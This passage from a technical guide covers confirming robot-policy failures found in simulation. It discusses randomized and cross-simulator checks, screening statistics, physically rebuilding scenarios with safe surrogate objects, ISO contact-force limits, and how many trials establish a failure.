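The third check varies the scenario at random, as the engineer does when moving a candidate inward. The engineer can vary the tapered mug's mass and friction, the delay between a camera image and the arm's response, and the camera's exact position and angle.

Randomization makes any task harder, so the engineer should also run an ordinary mug with the same random settings. If the policy drops the tapered mug in 32 of 50 rollouts and the ordinary one in 9, the candidate passes. If it drops the ordinary mug in 30, the ranges may be too wide or the policy may be fragile in general, and the test shows no special weakness with tapered mugs.

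When a failure occurs only at certain settings, measuring the real object is often better than discarding the candidate. Suppose the simulated arm drops the mug only when the mug's friction coefficient is below 0.3. A tilt test, which tilts a surface until the mug starts to slide, gives an approximate value for the real mug's coefficient. If that value is 0.25, the candidate should stay on the list.

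In *RoboBuilder*, Nehme, Nam and colleagues (2026) used a similar check for the opposite purpose, to decide which simulated successes were worth building. In their benchmark, coding agents design small robots that cross obstacles, using toy-like bricks, motors and a printed part. After a design failed on the real course, the agent could correct its simulator and redesign the robot. The new version had to pass at least three of five simulations that varied motor speed, torque, start time and any physical parameters the agent had marked as uncertain. Redesign removed 72% of the failures on the two easier levels, but the agents had also seen videos of the failures, so it isn't clear how much the randomized check contributed.

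Randomization helps only if the ranges include the real values. Nehme and colleagues first built their simulator from public data about the parts. The first 15 designs that passed in simulation all failed to cross the real course, in 44 attempts. One error was the resistance of a friction pin, which they assumed was 24.5 newton-millimeters but later measured at 4.5. Varying the assumed value by even 50% would have lowered it only to about 12. After an agent calibrated the simulator with measurements and videos, 66% of simulated passes were reproduced on the real course.

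### A second physics engine

The last check before using hardware is to rebuild the scenario in a simulator with a different physics engine. This takes considerable work because it means transferring the robot, its controller, the objects and the cameras.

A scenario copied to a second simulator may fail only because it transferred poorly. In *SimEX* (2026), a coding agent developed robot tools in one simulator and then used them in another. Two methods that relied on these tools had success rates near zero in the second simulator at first, but improved sharply after one rollout and one repair. The engineer should therefore run ordinary scenarios in the second simulator first. If the arm can't lift an ordinary mug there, its failure to lift a tapered one isn't useful evidence.

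Matching success rates are a useful sign of a good transfer but, like a perfect ranking, they don't show that the same scenarios fail. *Tabero* (2026) moved LIBERO benchmark tasks from MuJoCo to Isaac Lab, which uses PhysX. On one group of tasks, the success rate was 86% in MuJoCo and 83% in Isaac Lab. Changing the gripper had a much larger effect than changing the physics engine, cutting the success rate to 42% or less.

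### Searching in several simulators at once

The most detailed tests of agreement between simulators come from research on cars. In *Two is Better Than One*, Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023) searched separately in two simulators, BeamNG and Udacity, for roads on which a neural network failed to keep a car in its lane. They then tested the roads from each search in the other simulator. For each type of road, defined by its number of turns and sharpest curve, they multiplied the failure rates from the two simulators, so a type on which the car failed in only one simulator scored zero.

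They compared these scores with failure rates in a third simulator, a detailed software model of a small electric car. In four of six comparisons, the combined score correlated more strongly with those rates than either simulator's score alone. For a network called DAVE-2, for example, the correlation was 0.71, compared with 0.65 for BeamNG and 0.58 for Udacity.

This method can waste hours of each search on failures that exist in only one simulator. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025) introduced MultiSim, which runs every proposed road in two simulators during the search. It favors roads that differ from those already tried and that make the car stray far from the center of its lane, by similar distances in both simulators.

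Sorokin and colleagues then checked the results in a third simulator, which the search had not used. They selected up to three failing roads of each type and ran each one five times. They called a failure valid only if the car left its lane in all five runs. On average, 70% of MultiSim's failures were valid, compared with 65% when they searched in two simulators separately and re-ran the tests afterward, and 47% when they searched in one simulator.

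The difference between 70% and 47% overstates the benefit of joint search. A failure from a single-simulator search counted as valid only if it recurred in both other simulators, whereas a failure from MultiSim had already occurred in two and had to recur in only one more. If every additional simulator reproduced 70% of the failures it received, 49% of the single-simulator failures would recur in both ($0.7^2$), close to the actual 47%. The comparison with re-running tests afterward is fairer because failures from both methods had to pass the same final check, and joint search's average advantage in that comparison was only five percentage points.

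Results also varied a lot between pairs of simulators, and a pair that works well for one policy may work poorly for another. With BeamNG and Donkey, 99% of the failures found for DAVE-2 were valid, but only about 25% were valid for TCP, a network that also uses a planned path. With BeamNG and Udacity, 80% of the failures found for TCP were valid.

Sorokin and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict disagreements between simulators from the shape of the road. For DAVE-2, the disagreements mostly lay between the regions of success and failure, as would be expected if the boundary differs slightly between simulators.

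### Predicting when simulators will agree

Running every scenario in a high-fidelity simulator takes a lot of computation and may be unnecessary if a low-fidelity one would give the same outcome. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to predict from a scenario's parameters whether the two outcomes would match. They tested two automated driving systems, Autoware Mini and FrenetiX. The low-fidelity simulators used simplified vehicle motion and gave the driving system exact information about its surroundings, while the high-fidelity ones used detailed physics.

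SimFusion trains its classifiers on 592 scenarios run in both a fast and a slow simulator. During a search, it uses the fast simulator if the predicted chance that the two agree is above 80%, and the slow one otherwise. In experiments with equal time budgets, it found an average of 156 failures per search that held in the slow simulator, compared with 74 for a search that used only the slow simulator. It also needed 31% fewer runs of the slow simulator.

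The results on agreement are less encouraging for screening. The low-compute and high-compute simulators agreed in 78.5% of the scenarios for Autoware Mini and 62.3% for FrenetiX, but nearly always because both showed a success. Only 6.5% and 9.3% of the failures in the low-compute simulators recurred in the high-compute ones. The study also describes missed failures as more common than false ones, which doesn't fit these percentages. If the published precision and recall figures are swapped, 11% and 25% of the failures recurred. In one of the three driving scenarios, six searches that used only the low-compute simulator found no failures that recurred in the high-compute one.

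A classifier can therefore predict agreement well overall and still be of little use for screening candidates, which have all failed in the first simulator. For screening, the classifier has to be accurate on failures in particular, and Sorokin and colleagues don't report that accuracy separately.

None of these driving studies tested the failures on a physical car. There also seems to be no published study that ran a manipulation policy's failures in a second simulator and then tried them on a robot. The closest is the comparison by Biagiola and colleagues, which used a software model of a real car as its reference. We therefore don't know how much more likely a failure is to reproduce on hardware when a second simulator also shows it. To find out, researchers would have to compare reproduction rates on the robot between candidates on which the simulators agree and those on which they disagree.

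### What a screen does to a list of candidates

A calculation with invented numbers shows what a screen could achieve. Suppose a search returns 100 candidates, of which 30 are real, meaning that they would also fail on the robot. A screen keeps 80% of the real ones and 20% of the false ones:

| | Real | False | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before screening | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Kept | 24 | 14 | 38 |
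| Rejected | 6 | 56 | 62 |

Screening raises the share of candidates that are real failures from 30% to 63% and cuts the number to try on hardware from 100 to 38, but it discards six real failures. The 63% follows from Bayes' theorem, and the formula for the reproduction rate of failures from a video model gives the same value with $b = 0.3$, $h = 0.8$ and $f = 0.2$.

A second screen with the same accuracy and independent errors would leave about 19 real candidates and 3 false ones, raising the share of real ones to 87%. But the two screens together would reject 11 of the 30 real failures, and four such screens would reject 18. An engineer who wants to find as many real failures as possible can use the later screens to decide which candidates to try first, without rejecting any.

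### When simulators share a fault

The calculation assumes that the screen can recognize 80% of the false candidates. It can't do this for a false candidate whose cause is also present in the screen. Suppose the screen is a second simulator that shares some faults with the first, and that it keeps every false candidate those faults produced. It still keeps 80% of the real candidates and 20% of the other false ones:

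| Share of false candidates caused by shared faults | Candidates kept | Real ones among them | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38 | 24 | 63% |
| 25% | 52 | 24 | 46% |
| 50% | 66 | 24 | 36% |
| 75% | 80 | 24 | 30% |
| 100% | 94 | 24 | 26% |

At 75%, the screen is no better than choosing candidates at random. Above 75%, the screen makes the list worse because it discards some real failures and keeps nearly all the false ones.

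Two simulators can share a fault if they use the same physics engine. RoboTwin runs on SAPIEN and RoboDojo on Isaac Sim, but both use PhysX, whose contact errors can throw objects out of containers. In RoboDojo, Zhou and colleagues found such ejections in 7 of 40 rollouts of the XR-1 policy, and all seven rollouts failed. If a simulated mug flies off a shelf in SAPIEN and again in Isaac Sim, the second failure adds little evidence against the policy.

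MuJoCo would be a better check on PhysX for this kind of error because it separates overlapping objects more gently. Bullet, a third engine, would also be a better check with its default settings, but when Zhou and colleagues made it correct overlaps more aggressively, it pushed the can out at ten meters per second instead of one.

MultiSim's results may also partly reflect similarities between its simulators. Udacity and Donkey both run on the Unity game engine and treat the car as a rigid body, whereas BeamNG lets it deform. When the search used BeamNG and Donkey, the final check took place in Udacity, whose similarity to Donkey could have raised the 99% validity rate for DAVE-2. Shared software doesn't guarantee agreement, though. When the search used BeamNG and Udacity and the final check took place in Donkey, only 55% of the failures were valid.

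Two unrelated engines give the same wrong result if they receive the same wrong inputs. When an engineer copies a scene from one simulator to another, errors such as a filled-in collision shape, an incorrect mass, an unrealistic texture or a faulty failure criterion carry over. The pairs of simulators in *SimEX* differed in object models, rendering and system parameters as well as physics. Differing in all of these is a good standard for independence, but it means building the scene twice.

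### Testing rejected candidates

Some rejected candidates are worth trying on hardware. In the invented example, 6 of the 62 rejected candidates are real failures, so each has about a 10% chance of failing on the robot. The engineer may be able to ignore that risk if the robot would only knock over an empty plastic cup. But if it would pour boiling water over someone's hand, 10% is far too high to dismiss after a few simulations, and the engineer should test the scenario with a safe substitute for the water.

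The other reason to run some rejected candidates on the robot is to measure how many real failures the screen discards. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin and colleagues sampled scenarios that had succeeded in the simulator that uses less compute and ran them in the one that uses more. In the second simulator, 20% of the sampled scenarios failed for Autoware's emergency braking and 16% failed for FrenetiX.

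The same method works with a robot. Suppose an engineer tries 19 of the 38 accepted candidates and 12 reproduce, then tries 20 randomly chosen rejected ones and 2 reproduce. Scaled up, these results give an estimated 24 real failures among the accepted candidates and about 6 among the rejected ones, so the screen keeps about 79% of the real failures. This estimate is rough because the 95% confidence interval for 2 out of 20 is 1% to 32%. Even if the figure of 24 is exact, the screen could be keeping anywhere from 55% to 97%.

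It helps to record which check rejected each candidate and to include candidates rejected by each check in the sample. If the rejected candidates that reproduce on the robot all failed the second-engine check, the second simulator is probably wrong about something that matters for this task. The engineer should then repair it or stop using it to reject candidates.

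## Rebuilding the scenario physically and safely

To test the tapered mug on a robot, the engineer has to reproduce the values in the scenario file with a real mug and table, and none will match exactly. A large enough mismatch can make the failure disappear or cause a different one.

### How closely the bench has to match

Simulation can show which errors matter. The engineer changes one setting at a time, runs about 50 rollouts at each of several values, and notes where the failure rate has fallen halfway to that of an ordinary scenario. If the simulated arm drops the tapered mug 70% of the time and an ordinary mug 10% of the time, the halfway point is 40%. The distance from the candidate's setting to that point is the tolerance. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

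| Setting | Tolerance in simulation | Error on the bench |
|---|---|---|
| Position on the table | 15 mm | 4 mm |
| Direction of the handle | 12° | 3° |
| Width where the fingers close | 2 mm | 0.3 mm |
| Mass | 50 g | 1 g |
| Friction against the fingers | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Brightness | 30% | 7% |
| Zero position of the shoulder joint | 1.5° | 0.5° |

Friction needs the most care here because its measurement error is 40% of the tolerance. A kitchen scale is more than accurate enough for the mass.

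Several small errors can add up, and some properties interact. In *ROBOGATE*, for example, heavier objects needed more friction. The engineer should also run about 100 rollouts in which all the settings vary at once, each by up to its bench error. If the failure rate stays near 70%, the bench is accurate enough, as far as simulation can show.

After building the scene, the engineer should enter the measured values into the simulator and rerun the policy. If the simulated arm now carries the mug safely, the simulator no longer predicts a failure in the rebuilt scene, so a success on the real robot would not be evidence that the simulator is wrong.

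### Matching position, shape, friction and light

Hickok positioned real objects by projecting the outlines of the simulated ones into the overhead camera's view. To do the same, an engineer overlays the simulated mug's outline on the live image and moves the real mug until the edges line up. For a camera at height $Z$ above the table, with a focal length of $f$ pixels, an error of $\Delta u$ pixels in the image corresponds to a position error of

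$$\Delta x = \frac{Z\,\Delta u}{f}$$

With a camera 80 centimeters above the table and a focal length of 600 pixels, one pixel covers 1.3 millimeters of the table. The mug's outline has to account for its height, because the rim of a ten-centimeter mug standing 30 centimeters to the side of the camera lines up with a point on the table four centimeters further out. Removing the mug and putting it back ten times shows how repeatable the placement is.

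Cameras and lamps can also change during a series of trials. Hickok compared the overhead view with a reference image before each of 225 physical rollouts. The camera never moved by more than 2.6 pixels, which would be 3.5 millimeters in the example above, and the brightness never changed by more than 7%. It helps to block daylight and switch off the camera's automatic exposure and color correction. A reference image reveals drift, but not whether the real scene looked like the simulated one to begin with. Comparing planned motions, as for detecting rendering errors, can check this.

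A 3D printer can copy an altered shape, as in the trials by Goel and colleagues, but the print will have a different weight and surface. Suppose the printed mug weighs 180 grams, with its center of mass 50 millimeters above the base, and the simulated mug weighs 450 grams, with its center of mass at 45 millimeters. The engineer has to add 270 grams, centered at a height of

$$\frac{450 \times 45 - 180 \times 50}{270} \approx 42 \text{ mm}$$

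If the engineer instead glues all the extra weight inside the base, at a height of five millimeters, the total weight is right but the center of mass is only 23 millimeters up. The mug will be harder to tip over and will swing differently in the gripper.

When a mug slips while the arm carries it, the relevant friction is between the mug and the finger pads, so a tilt test should use a board covered with the pad material. The coefficient of friction is the tangent of the angle at which the mug slides. An angle of 14 degrees gives 0.25, and an error of one degree changes the result by about 0.02. A pull test is more realistic because rubber's friction can depend on how hard it is pressed. The gripper squeezes the mug with a known force $N$, and the engineer pulls the mug with a spring scale until it slips at force $F$. With two fingers, the coefficient is $F/(2N)$.

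The friction value in the scenario file may not be comparable with this measurement. Simulators usually store a coefficient for each object and combine the two when the objects touch, and the pull test result should be compared with the combined value. If the mug has 0.2 and the fingers 0.8, PhysX uses the average by default, 0.5, while MuJoCo uses the larger value, 0.8.

### Checking the robot and recording mismatches

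The real arm also has to move to the same places as the simulated one. Hickok aligned the arm's joint calibration with the simulated arm before running the policies, and notes that motor zero positions differ between individual low-cost arms of this type. If the gripper is 30 centimeters from the shoulder, a one-degree error at the shoulder moves it about five millimeters. The engineer can check for such errors by commanding the arm to touch several marked points on the table and measuring how far it misses. The engineer also needs to measure the delay between a command and the motion, since a simulator may assume that the arm responds at once.

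Some mismatches will remain, and the engineer should record the size of each and its effect in simulation. Hickok's notes on the lighter bin made it possible to explain many failures that simulation had missed. The measurements are worth repeating at the end, because objects wear. Hickok cites a group of test arms where this happened during an evaluation.

### Surrogate objects

Some failures would be too dangerous to repeat exactly. For these, the engineer needs a surrogate object, a safe stand-in that keeps every property the failure depends on. If the policy uses cameras, those properties include the object's appearance.

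Simulation can help the engineer identify these properties. The engineer gives the simulated object the surrogate's mass, shape, friction and appearance, then checks whether the policy still fails as often. This works only for properties that the simulator models, so the engineer has to examine the others separately.

Suppose a search finds that a robot spills freshly made tea on a seated person's hand in 12 of 20 simulated rollouts. Peng and colleagues included the same kind of hazard in their benchmark, where 26 tasks require a policy to carry a filled container without spilling. For a physical trial, the engineer can replace the tea with room-temperature water, dyed to match, and the hand with a realistic model. The spill may depend on these properties:

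- **Weight and fill level.** Water near boiling is about 4% less dense than at room temperature. If the engineer fills the mug with 300 milliliters of cold water, to keep the same distance between the surface and the rim, it will weigh about 11 grams more than the tea. This is acceptable if simulation shows a tolerance of 50 grams.
- **Viscosity.** Hot water has only about 30% of the viscosity of cold water, so waves in the mug last longer. The engineer can compare water at 10 °C and 40 °C, which differ in viscosity by a factor of two. If the robot spills about the same amount of each, viscosity probably matters little.
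- **Steam.** Steam could blur the image from a wrist camera. The engineer can photograph a mug of hot tea with the arm switched off, give the images to the policy, and compare its planned motions with those for a cold mug.
- **Heat at the fingers.** A hot mug may soften the finger pads and change their grip. A pull test with a hot, sealed mug would show this without any risk of a spill.

To measure the spill, the engineer weighs the mug before and after each rollout and puts absorbent paper under and around the model hand. The dye shows where the water landed, and the weight gained by the paper on the hand shows how much water reached the hand. Before the first trial, the engineer has to decide how much water counts as a failure, for example one gram on the hand.

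The same reasoning applies to other hazards:

| Hazard | Possible replacement | What it has to keep | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blade | Blunt knife | Mass, balance, grip, shape and shine | How the knife moves once a sharp edge cuts into something |
| Hot liquid | Dyed water at room temperature | Fill level, weight and color | How badly it would burn someone |
| Glass | Clear plastic with added weight | Shape, mass, friction, transparency and reflections | Whether it breaks and where the pieces go |
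| Heavy object near a person | The same object, with a dummy in place of the person | The object's full weight and the person's appearance and position | How a person would react |
| Falling humanoid | The same robot on a slack safety line | Freedom to move until it falls | Damage from hitting the floor |

Replacing the heavy object with a light one would be a mistake, because the weight may be why the robot drops it. A trial with a blunt knife is valid only until the moment a sharp one would have started to cut. After that, the blunt knife pushes back instead of passing through the bread, and it may twist in the gripper.

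Another approach is to keep the blade and add sensors. *Safely and autonomously cutting meat with a collaborative robot arm* describes a restricted workspace for the robot and a knife with a proximity sensor and a motion sensor to detect contact. The sensors change the knife's weight and appearance, which is a drawback when reproducing a failure.

### Contact limits and where they come from

Even with a surrogate, the robot can hurt someone. The simplest protection is to stop the robot when anyone enters an exclusion zone around it. If detecting a person and stopping the arm takes half a second, someone walking at 1.6 meters per second covers 80 centimeters in that time. The zone has to allow for that distance, as well as the arm's own movement, objects it might throw, and sensor errors.

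If a person has to stay within the robot's reach, or if the candidate failure is a collision with a person, the engineer needs limits on contact force and pressure. The main source is ISO 10218-2, an international standard for industrial robot cells. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) compared its 2025 edition with the previous one in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*. The new edition takes over the force and pressure limits for 29 body regions from an earlier specification, ISO/TS 15066, and requires contact forces and pressures to be measured. For the face, ISO/TS 15066 allows a force of up to 65 newtons and a pressure of up to 110 newtons per square centimeter, according to *Acceptance of Industrial Collaborative Robots by People With Disabilities in Sheltered Workshops*.

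As IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* explains, the European Union recognized the 2025 edition as a harmonized standard in September 2026, so machines that follow it are presumed to meet the legal safety requirements it covers. But ISO (2025) excludes consumer robots, service robots used around the public, and dangerous loads such as molten metal and acids. A laboratory testing a household robot can use the standard's limits, but following them doesn't show that the robot is safe in a home.

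The limits are mostly based on pain. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, trace them to experiments at the University of Mainz, in which researchers slowly pressed on 29 parts of the body in 100 healthy adults until it began to hurt. For impacts shorter than half a second, ISO/TS 15066 allows at least twice as much force. Zanella and colleagues also show how a force limit becomes a speed limit. They treat the robot and the body part as two masses with a spring between them, and require that the force at maximum compression stay below the limit:

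$$v_{\max} = \frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{k}}\sqrt{\frac{1}{m_R}+\frac{1}{m_H}}$$

Here $F_{\max}$ is the force limit, $k$ the stiffness of the tissue, $m_H$ the effective mass of the body part, and $m_R$ that of the robot. ISO/TS 15066 estimates $m_R$ as the load plus half the mass of the robot's moving parts. This estimate is often too cautious, but in some arm positions it is too low.

For example, an arm with 12 kilograms of moving parts, holding a 450-gram mug, has an effective mass of 6.45 kilograms. A human forearm counts as 2 kilograms ($m_H$). Suppose the forearm's stiffness is 40 newtons per millimeter and the force limits are 150 newtons for slow contact and 300 for a brief impact. The arm may hit a forearm that is free to move at up to 1.2 meters per second. If the forearm is trapped against the table, $m_H$ is effectively infinite and the 150-newton limit applies, so the maximum speed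 is 0.3 meters per second. The 2025 standard's "reduced speed" is at most 0.25 meters per second, just below this.

No speed calculated from the formula makes a real knife safe. The force limits are based on a contact area of about one square centimeter, and a corner that touches the face over a tenth of that area reaches the pressure limit at 11 newtons. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* notes that ISO/TS 15066 forbids any sharp shapes on the surface of a collaborative robot.

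### Measuring a collision without a person

Injury researchers have long used stand-ins for people. *Safety Evaluation of Physical Human-Robot Interaction via Crash-Testing* (Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger, 2007) reports tests of a lightweight robot arm at a German automobile club's crash-test facility. A dummy's readings still have to be interpreted correctly. Haddadin and colleagues later pointed out that two early robot studies had calculated a standard head-injury index using acceleration in meters per second squared instead of multiples of gravity. Because the index raises acceleration to the power of 2.5, this mistake makes the result about 300 times too high.

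Car-crash measures are of little use for assessing cuts, so Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger (*Soft-tissue injury in robotics*, 2010) tested robot-held sharp tools on biological tissue, to their knowledge for the first time in robotics. Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues (*Experimental Safety Study on Soft-tissue Injury in Robotics*, 2011) reported further experiments and proposed countermeasures. According to a later summary in *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration*, the tools penetrated deep into soft tissue when the robot had no collision detection.

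For blunt contact, a laboratory can measure force and pressure with a device that imitates a body part using a spring and a layer of rubber or foam. Zimmermann, Huelke and Clermont (2022), in *Experimental Comparison of Biofidel Measuring Devices*, applied the same impacts to three commercial devices. Peak forces differed by an average of 5%, and in one case the device oscillated, so a reading just below the limit is not clearly a pass.

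How the engineer mounts the device matters much more. In the spring model, fixing a body part in place multiplies the peak force at a given speed by $\sqrt{1 + m_R/m_H}$. This factor is about two for the forearm in the example, so a dummy arm bolted to the table would receive about twice the force of an arm that is free to move. The test specification ISO/PAS 5672 (ISO, 2023) provides separate methods for pinching and impact. For impacts, the engineer can use a measuring unit that moves, or use a fixed one and convert the result. The specification doesn't cover falls, electrical hazards or chemical hazards.

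*Towards Unconstrained Collision Injury Protection Data Sets* (2024) used pig feet as surrogates for human hands in free collisions, because injury limits from tests with clamped tissue may be too strict for a hand that can move.

### Humanoids on a safety line

A two-legged robot needs a different kind of fixture because cutting the power, which normally stops a table-mounted arm, may make a balancing robot fall over. The exclusion zone has to cover everywhere the robot could land, including its outstretched arms. An overhead gantry, a frame with a line attached to the robot's torso, can catch the robot before it hits the floor. The line should be slack in normal motion, and a force sensor in it should record when it goes tight. If the line supports the robot before the fall begins, the engineer can't count that rollout as unassisted.

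Safety standards for robots that need active control to stay upright are still in development. ISO has a committee draft, 25785-1, for industrial robots of this kind. It covers the robots themselves, and a second part will cover their applications. A revised standard for service robots, ISO/FDIS 13482, is in final draft and addresses physical contact with people. Prather argues in *The Future of Humanoid Standards* that existing standards overlook dynamic stability and untrained users. For now, a laboratory that wants to reproduce a fall will probably have to design and justify its own test.

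### When a fixture changes the outcome

A safety measure can prevent the failure it is meant to contain, or cause a new one. A safety tether may steady a humanoid or pull it sideways. A force limit may stop an arm just before it knocks something over. Slowing the robot has a particularly large effect, because halving the speed along the same path cuts the accelerations to a quarter. A mug that slips or spills at full speed may do neither at half speed. If the failure depends on fast motion, it is better to keep the full speed and move people out of reach.

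A fixture that never appeared in the policy's training images, such as a safety screen or a dummy, could also change where the robot reaches. To check for this before moving the robot, the engineer can photograph the scene with and without the fixture and compare the motions the policy plans from each photo.

The main test is to alternate runs of an ordinary, safe scenario with and without the fixture. If the robot succeeds in 18 of 20 rollouts without a safety line and 17 of 20 with it, the result rules out a very large effect, but the line could still be lowering the success rate by about 25 percentage points. Comparing the gripper's path, the motor currents and the force in the line can reveal smaller effects with the same number of rollouts.

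An ordinary scenario may also be too easy for the fixture to make a difference, so the engineer should repeat the comparison in a harmless scenario where the robot fails about half the time, such as carrying a heavy plastic mug with nobody nearby. If the fixture makes failures less common there, a failure with the fixture in place is strong evidence that the robot would also fail without it, but a success is only weak evidence that the robot would succeed without it. The reverse is true if the fixture makes failures more common.

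### What a surrogate leaves unconfirmed

If the robot repeatedly pours cold water on the model hand, that is strong evidence that it would also spill hot tea there, provided that viscosity, steam and heat at the fingers made no difference in the separate tests. The engineer can study the burn without the robot by pouring the measured amount of hot tea on a model hand with temperature sensors, since the cold-water test provides no evidence about the burn.

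Any conclusion about injury also depends on who might be hurt. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) points out that contact near a premature infant's head or airway needs evidence specific to that vulnerability, and that safety guarantees hold only if the contact and injury models behind them are valid. Limits measured on healthy adults may be too high for a child or a frail patient. A dummy also can't show whether a real person would pull their hand away or move it into the robot's path.

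A failure that doesn't recur with a surrogate is harder to interpret, because the simulator may have been wrong or the surrogate may have removed the cause. Suppose a steel knife slipped from the gripper in simulation, but a blunt plastic knife stays in the real gripper. The engineer should then simulate the plastic knife too. If the simulated gripper holds it, the physical trial hasn't tested the original candidate, and the next step is to repeat the trial with a blunt steel knife.

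## How many physical trials confirm a failure

Suppose the robot arm drops the tapered mug in a physical trial. If the arm also drops one ordinary mug in ten, this may just be one of its ordinary failures. Because the policy's outcomes vary, the number of trials needed depends on what the engineer wants to claim about its failure rate.

### Three claims and their tests

The examples below use the common standard that a result should have at most a 2.5% chance of arising if the claim is false. This is as strict as p < 0.05 in a two-sided test.

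| Claim | Test | Smallest result that can establish it |
|---|---|---|
| The failure can happen on the robot | Observe it in a valid trial | 1 failure |
| The failure rate exceeds a threshold, such as 50% | Exact binomial test | 6 failures in 6 trials |
| The failure rate exceeds that of a matched ordinary scenario | Fisher's exact test, or McNemar's test for paired trials | 4 failures in 4 trials, with none in 4 ordinary ones |

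The last two claims are the ones that make a candidate a confirmed failure, provided the engineer chose the test before the first trial.

One failure is enough for the first claim if the scene matched, the hardware worked and the scorer judged the outcome correctly. If the arm spills boiling water on someone's hand, the engineer may not need to know anything more. But the engineer learns little from one dropped mug, because the arm drops ordinary mugs too.

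A trial without a failure is even weaker evidence. After $n$ trials with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is $1-0.05^{1/n}$, or roughly $3/n$, as the survey *Physical AI* notes. Three such trials are compatible with a failure rate as high as 63%. The bound falls to 14% after twenty and to about 10% after thirty.

For the second claim, let $p_0$ be the threshold. The exact binomial test calculates how likely at least $k$ failures in $n$ trials would be if the true rate were only $p_0$:

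$$P(X \ge k) = \sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}\,p_0^{\,i}\,(1-p_0)^{n-i}$$

If the true failure rate were the ordinary 10%, three failures in three trials would have a probability of $0.1^3 = 0.001$, so the engineer can reject that rate. Three trials are too few to reject a rate of 50%, which would produce the same result one time in eight.

This calculation assumes the failure rate for ordinary mugs is known. If the engineer's only evidence about ordinary mugs is three trials without a failure, the comparison is much weaker. Under Fisher's test, chance alone would put all three failures in the tapered group one time in 20. That is 5%, above the 2.5% standard, so three trials of each scenario can never establish the third claim.

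McNemar's test suits trials that the engineer runs in pairs, one with the candidate and one with the control. It ignores pairs in which both trials had the same outcome. Let $b$ be the number of pairs in which only the candidate failed, and $c$ the number in which only the control did. If the two scenarios were equally hard, each of these pairs would be a coin flip, so

$$p = \sum_{i=b}^{b+c}\binom{b+c}{i}\frac{1}{2^{\,b+c}}$$

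If only the candidate fails in six pairs and no pair shows the reverse, the one-sided $p$ is $1/64$, which passes. *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026) uses a two-sided version for simulated episodes with identical seeds and starting states. On a real robot, the trials in a pair can share the time of day, the lighting and the mug's position, but never the exact starting state. Pairing saves trials only to the extent that these shared conditions affect both outcomes.

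### What small counts show

An exact binomial confidence interval contains every failure rate that the observed count does not rule out. For some typical results, the 95% intervals are:

| Failures | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 100% | 2.5% to 100% |
| 3 of 5 | 60% | 15% to 95% |
| 8 of 10 | 80% | 44% to 97% |
| 31 of 40 | 78% | 62% to 89% |

A result passes the threshold test if the lower end of its interval is above the threshold. Eight failures in ten trials don't establish a rate above 50%, since the interval starts at 44%, but 31 in 40 do. The last row shows the first altered plug that Goel and colleagues tested. Their second had 18 failures in 40 trials, with an interval of 29% to 62%, so it doesn't pass a 50% threshold, but it does pass a comparison with the normal plug.

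Comparing two confidence intervals by eye is a poor substitute for a statistical test. Suppose the robot drops the ordinary mug in 4 of 20 trials and the tapered one in 12 of 20. The intervals, 6% to 44% and 36% to 81%, overlap, but Fisher's exact test gives a one-sided p of 0.011. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), a study by the Toyota Research Institute (TRI), warns against comparing intervals by eye and runs a separate test for every comparison.

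All of these calculations require the number of trials, which many papers omit. Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, reviewed 113 methods for controlling robot hands and found trial counts for the reported success rates in only 70 of the papers.

### How many trials to plan

The engineer should choose the number of trials so that a real difference has a good chance, usually 80%, of passing the test. If $p_1$ is the candidate's true failure rate, $p_0$ the control's, and $\bar p$ their average, each scenario needs about

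$$n \approx \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}+0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_0(1-p_0)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_0)^2}$$

trials. To tell 30% from 10%, this gives 62 trials of each scenario. Fisher's test is cautious with small samples and needs about ten more:

| Candidate's true failure rate | Trials of each scenario, if the control fails 10% of the time |
|---|---|
| 30% | about 72 |
| 50% | about 25 |
| 70% | about 13 |

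If the engineer already knew from long experience that the ordinary rate was 10%, detecting a rate of 30% would take 29 trials of the candidate alone. Measuring the ordinary rate at the same time raises the total to 144. Candidates deep in the failure region need far fewer trials, which is a strong reason to prefer them.

Differences between mid-range rates are even harder to detect. *Physical AI* calculates that distinguishing 60% from 70% takes about 356 trials of each policy. *RoboLab* (2026) recommends at least 100 episodes per task to detect differences smaller than ten percentage points. But by the formula above, 100 trials of each policy would detect the gap between 60% and 70% only about a third of the time.

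Simulated rollouts can't make up for a shortage of physical trials, because the physical trials test whether the simulator was right about one particular scenario. Badithela and colleagues combine a few real trials with many simulated ones, but they are estimating a policy's average performance.

### Testing fifty candidates

Suppose a search returns 50 candidate failures and none is real, so the robot fails in each at its ordinary rate of 10%. If the engineer tries each candidate once, about five will fail and appear to be reproduced. If the engineer instead tests each candidate at the 2.5% significance level, the expected number of false confirmations is at most 1.25, but the chance of at least one is still as high as 72%.

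The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error by the number of tests. Each candidate then needs a p-value of at most $0.025/50 = 0.0005$, which limits the chance of any false confirmation to 2.5%. For a candidate with a true failure rate of 70%, this raises the number of trials needed of each scenario from about 13 to about 25. Holm's method gives the same protection and never confirms fewer candidates. It compares the smallest p-value with $0.025/50$, the next with $0.025/49$, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its limit.

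Engineers can often do better by using a first round of trials only to choose candidates, then testing those with fresh trials. Suppose that ten of the 50 candidates really fail 70% of the time and the other 40 fail 10% of the time. The engineer tries each four times and keeps those with at least two failures. This takes 200 trials and leaves about 11 candidates, nine of them real. The second round has to correct for only 11 tests, so about 20 trials of each candidate and 20 of its control are enough. The total is about 640 trials, compared with 2,500 for testing all 50 at the strict level. The chance of missing a real failure is slightly higher, about 27% instead of 20%.

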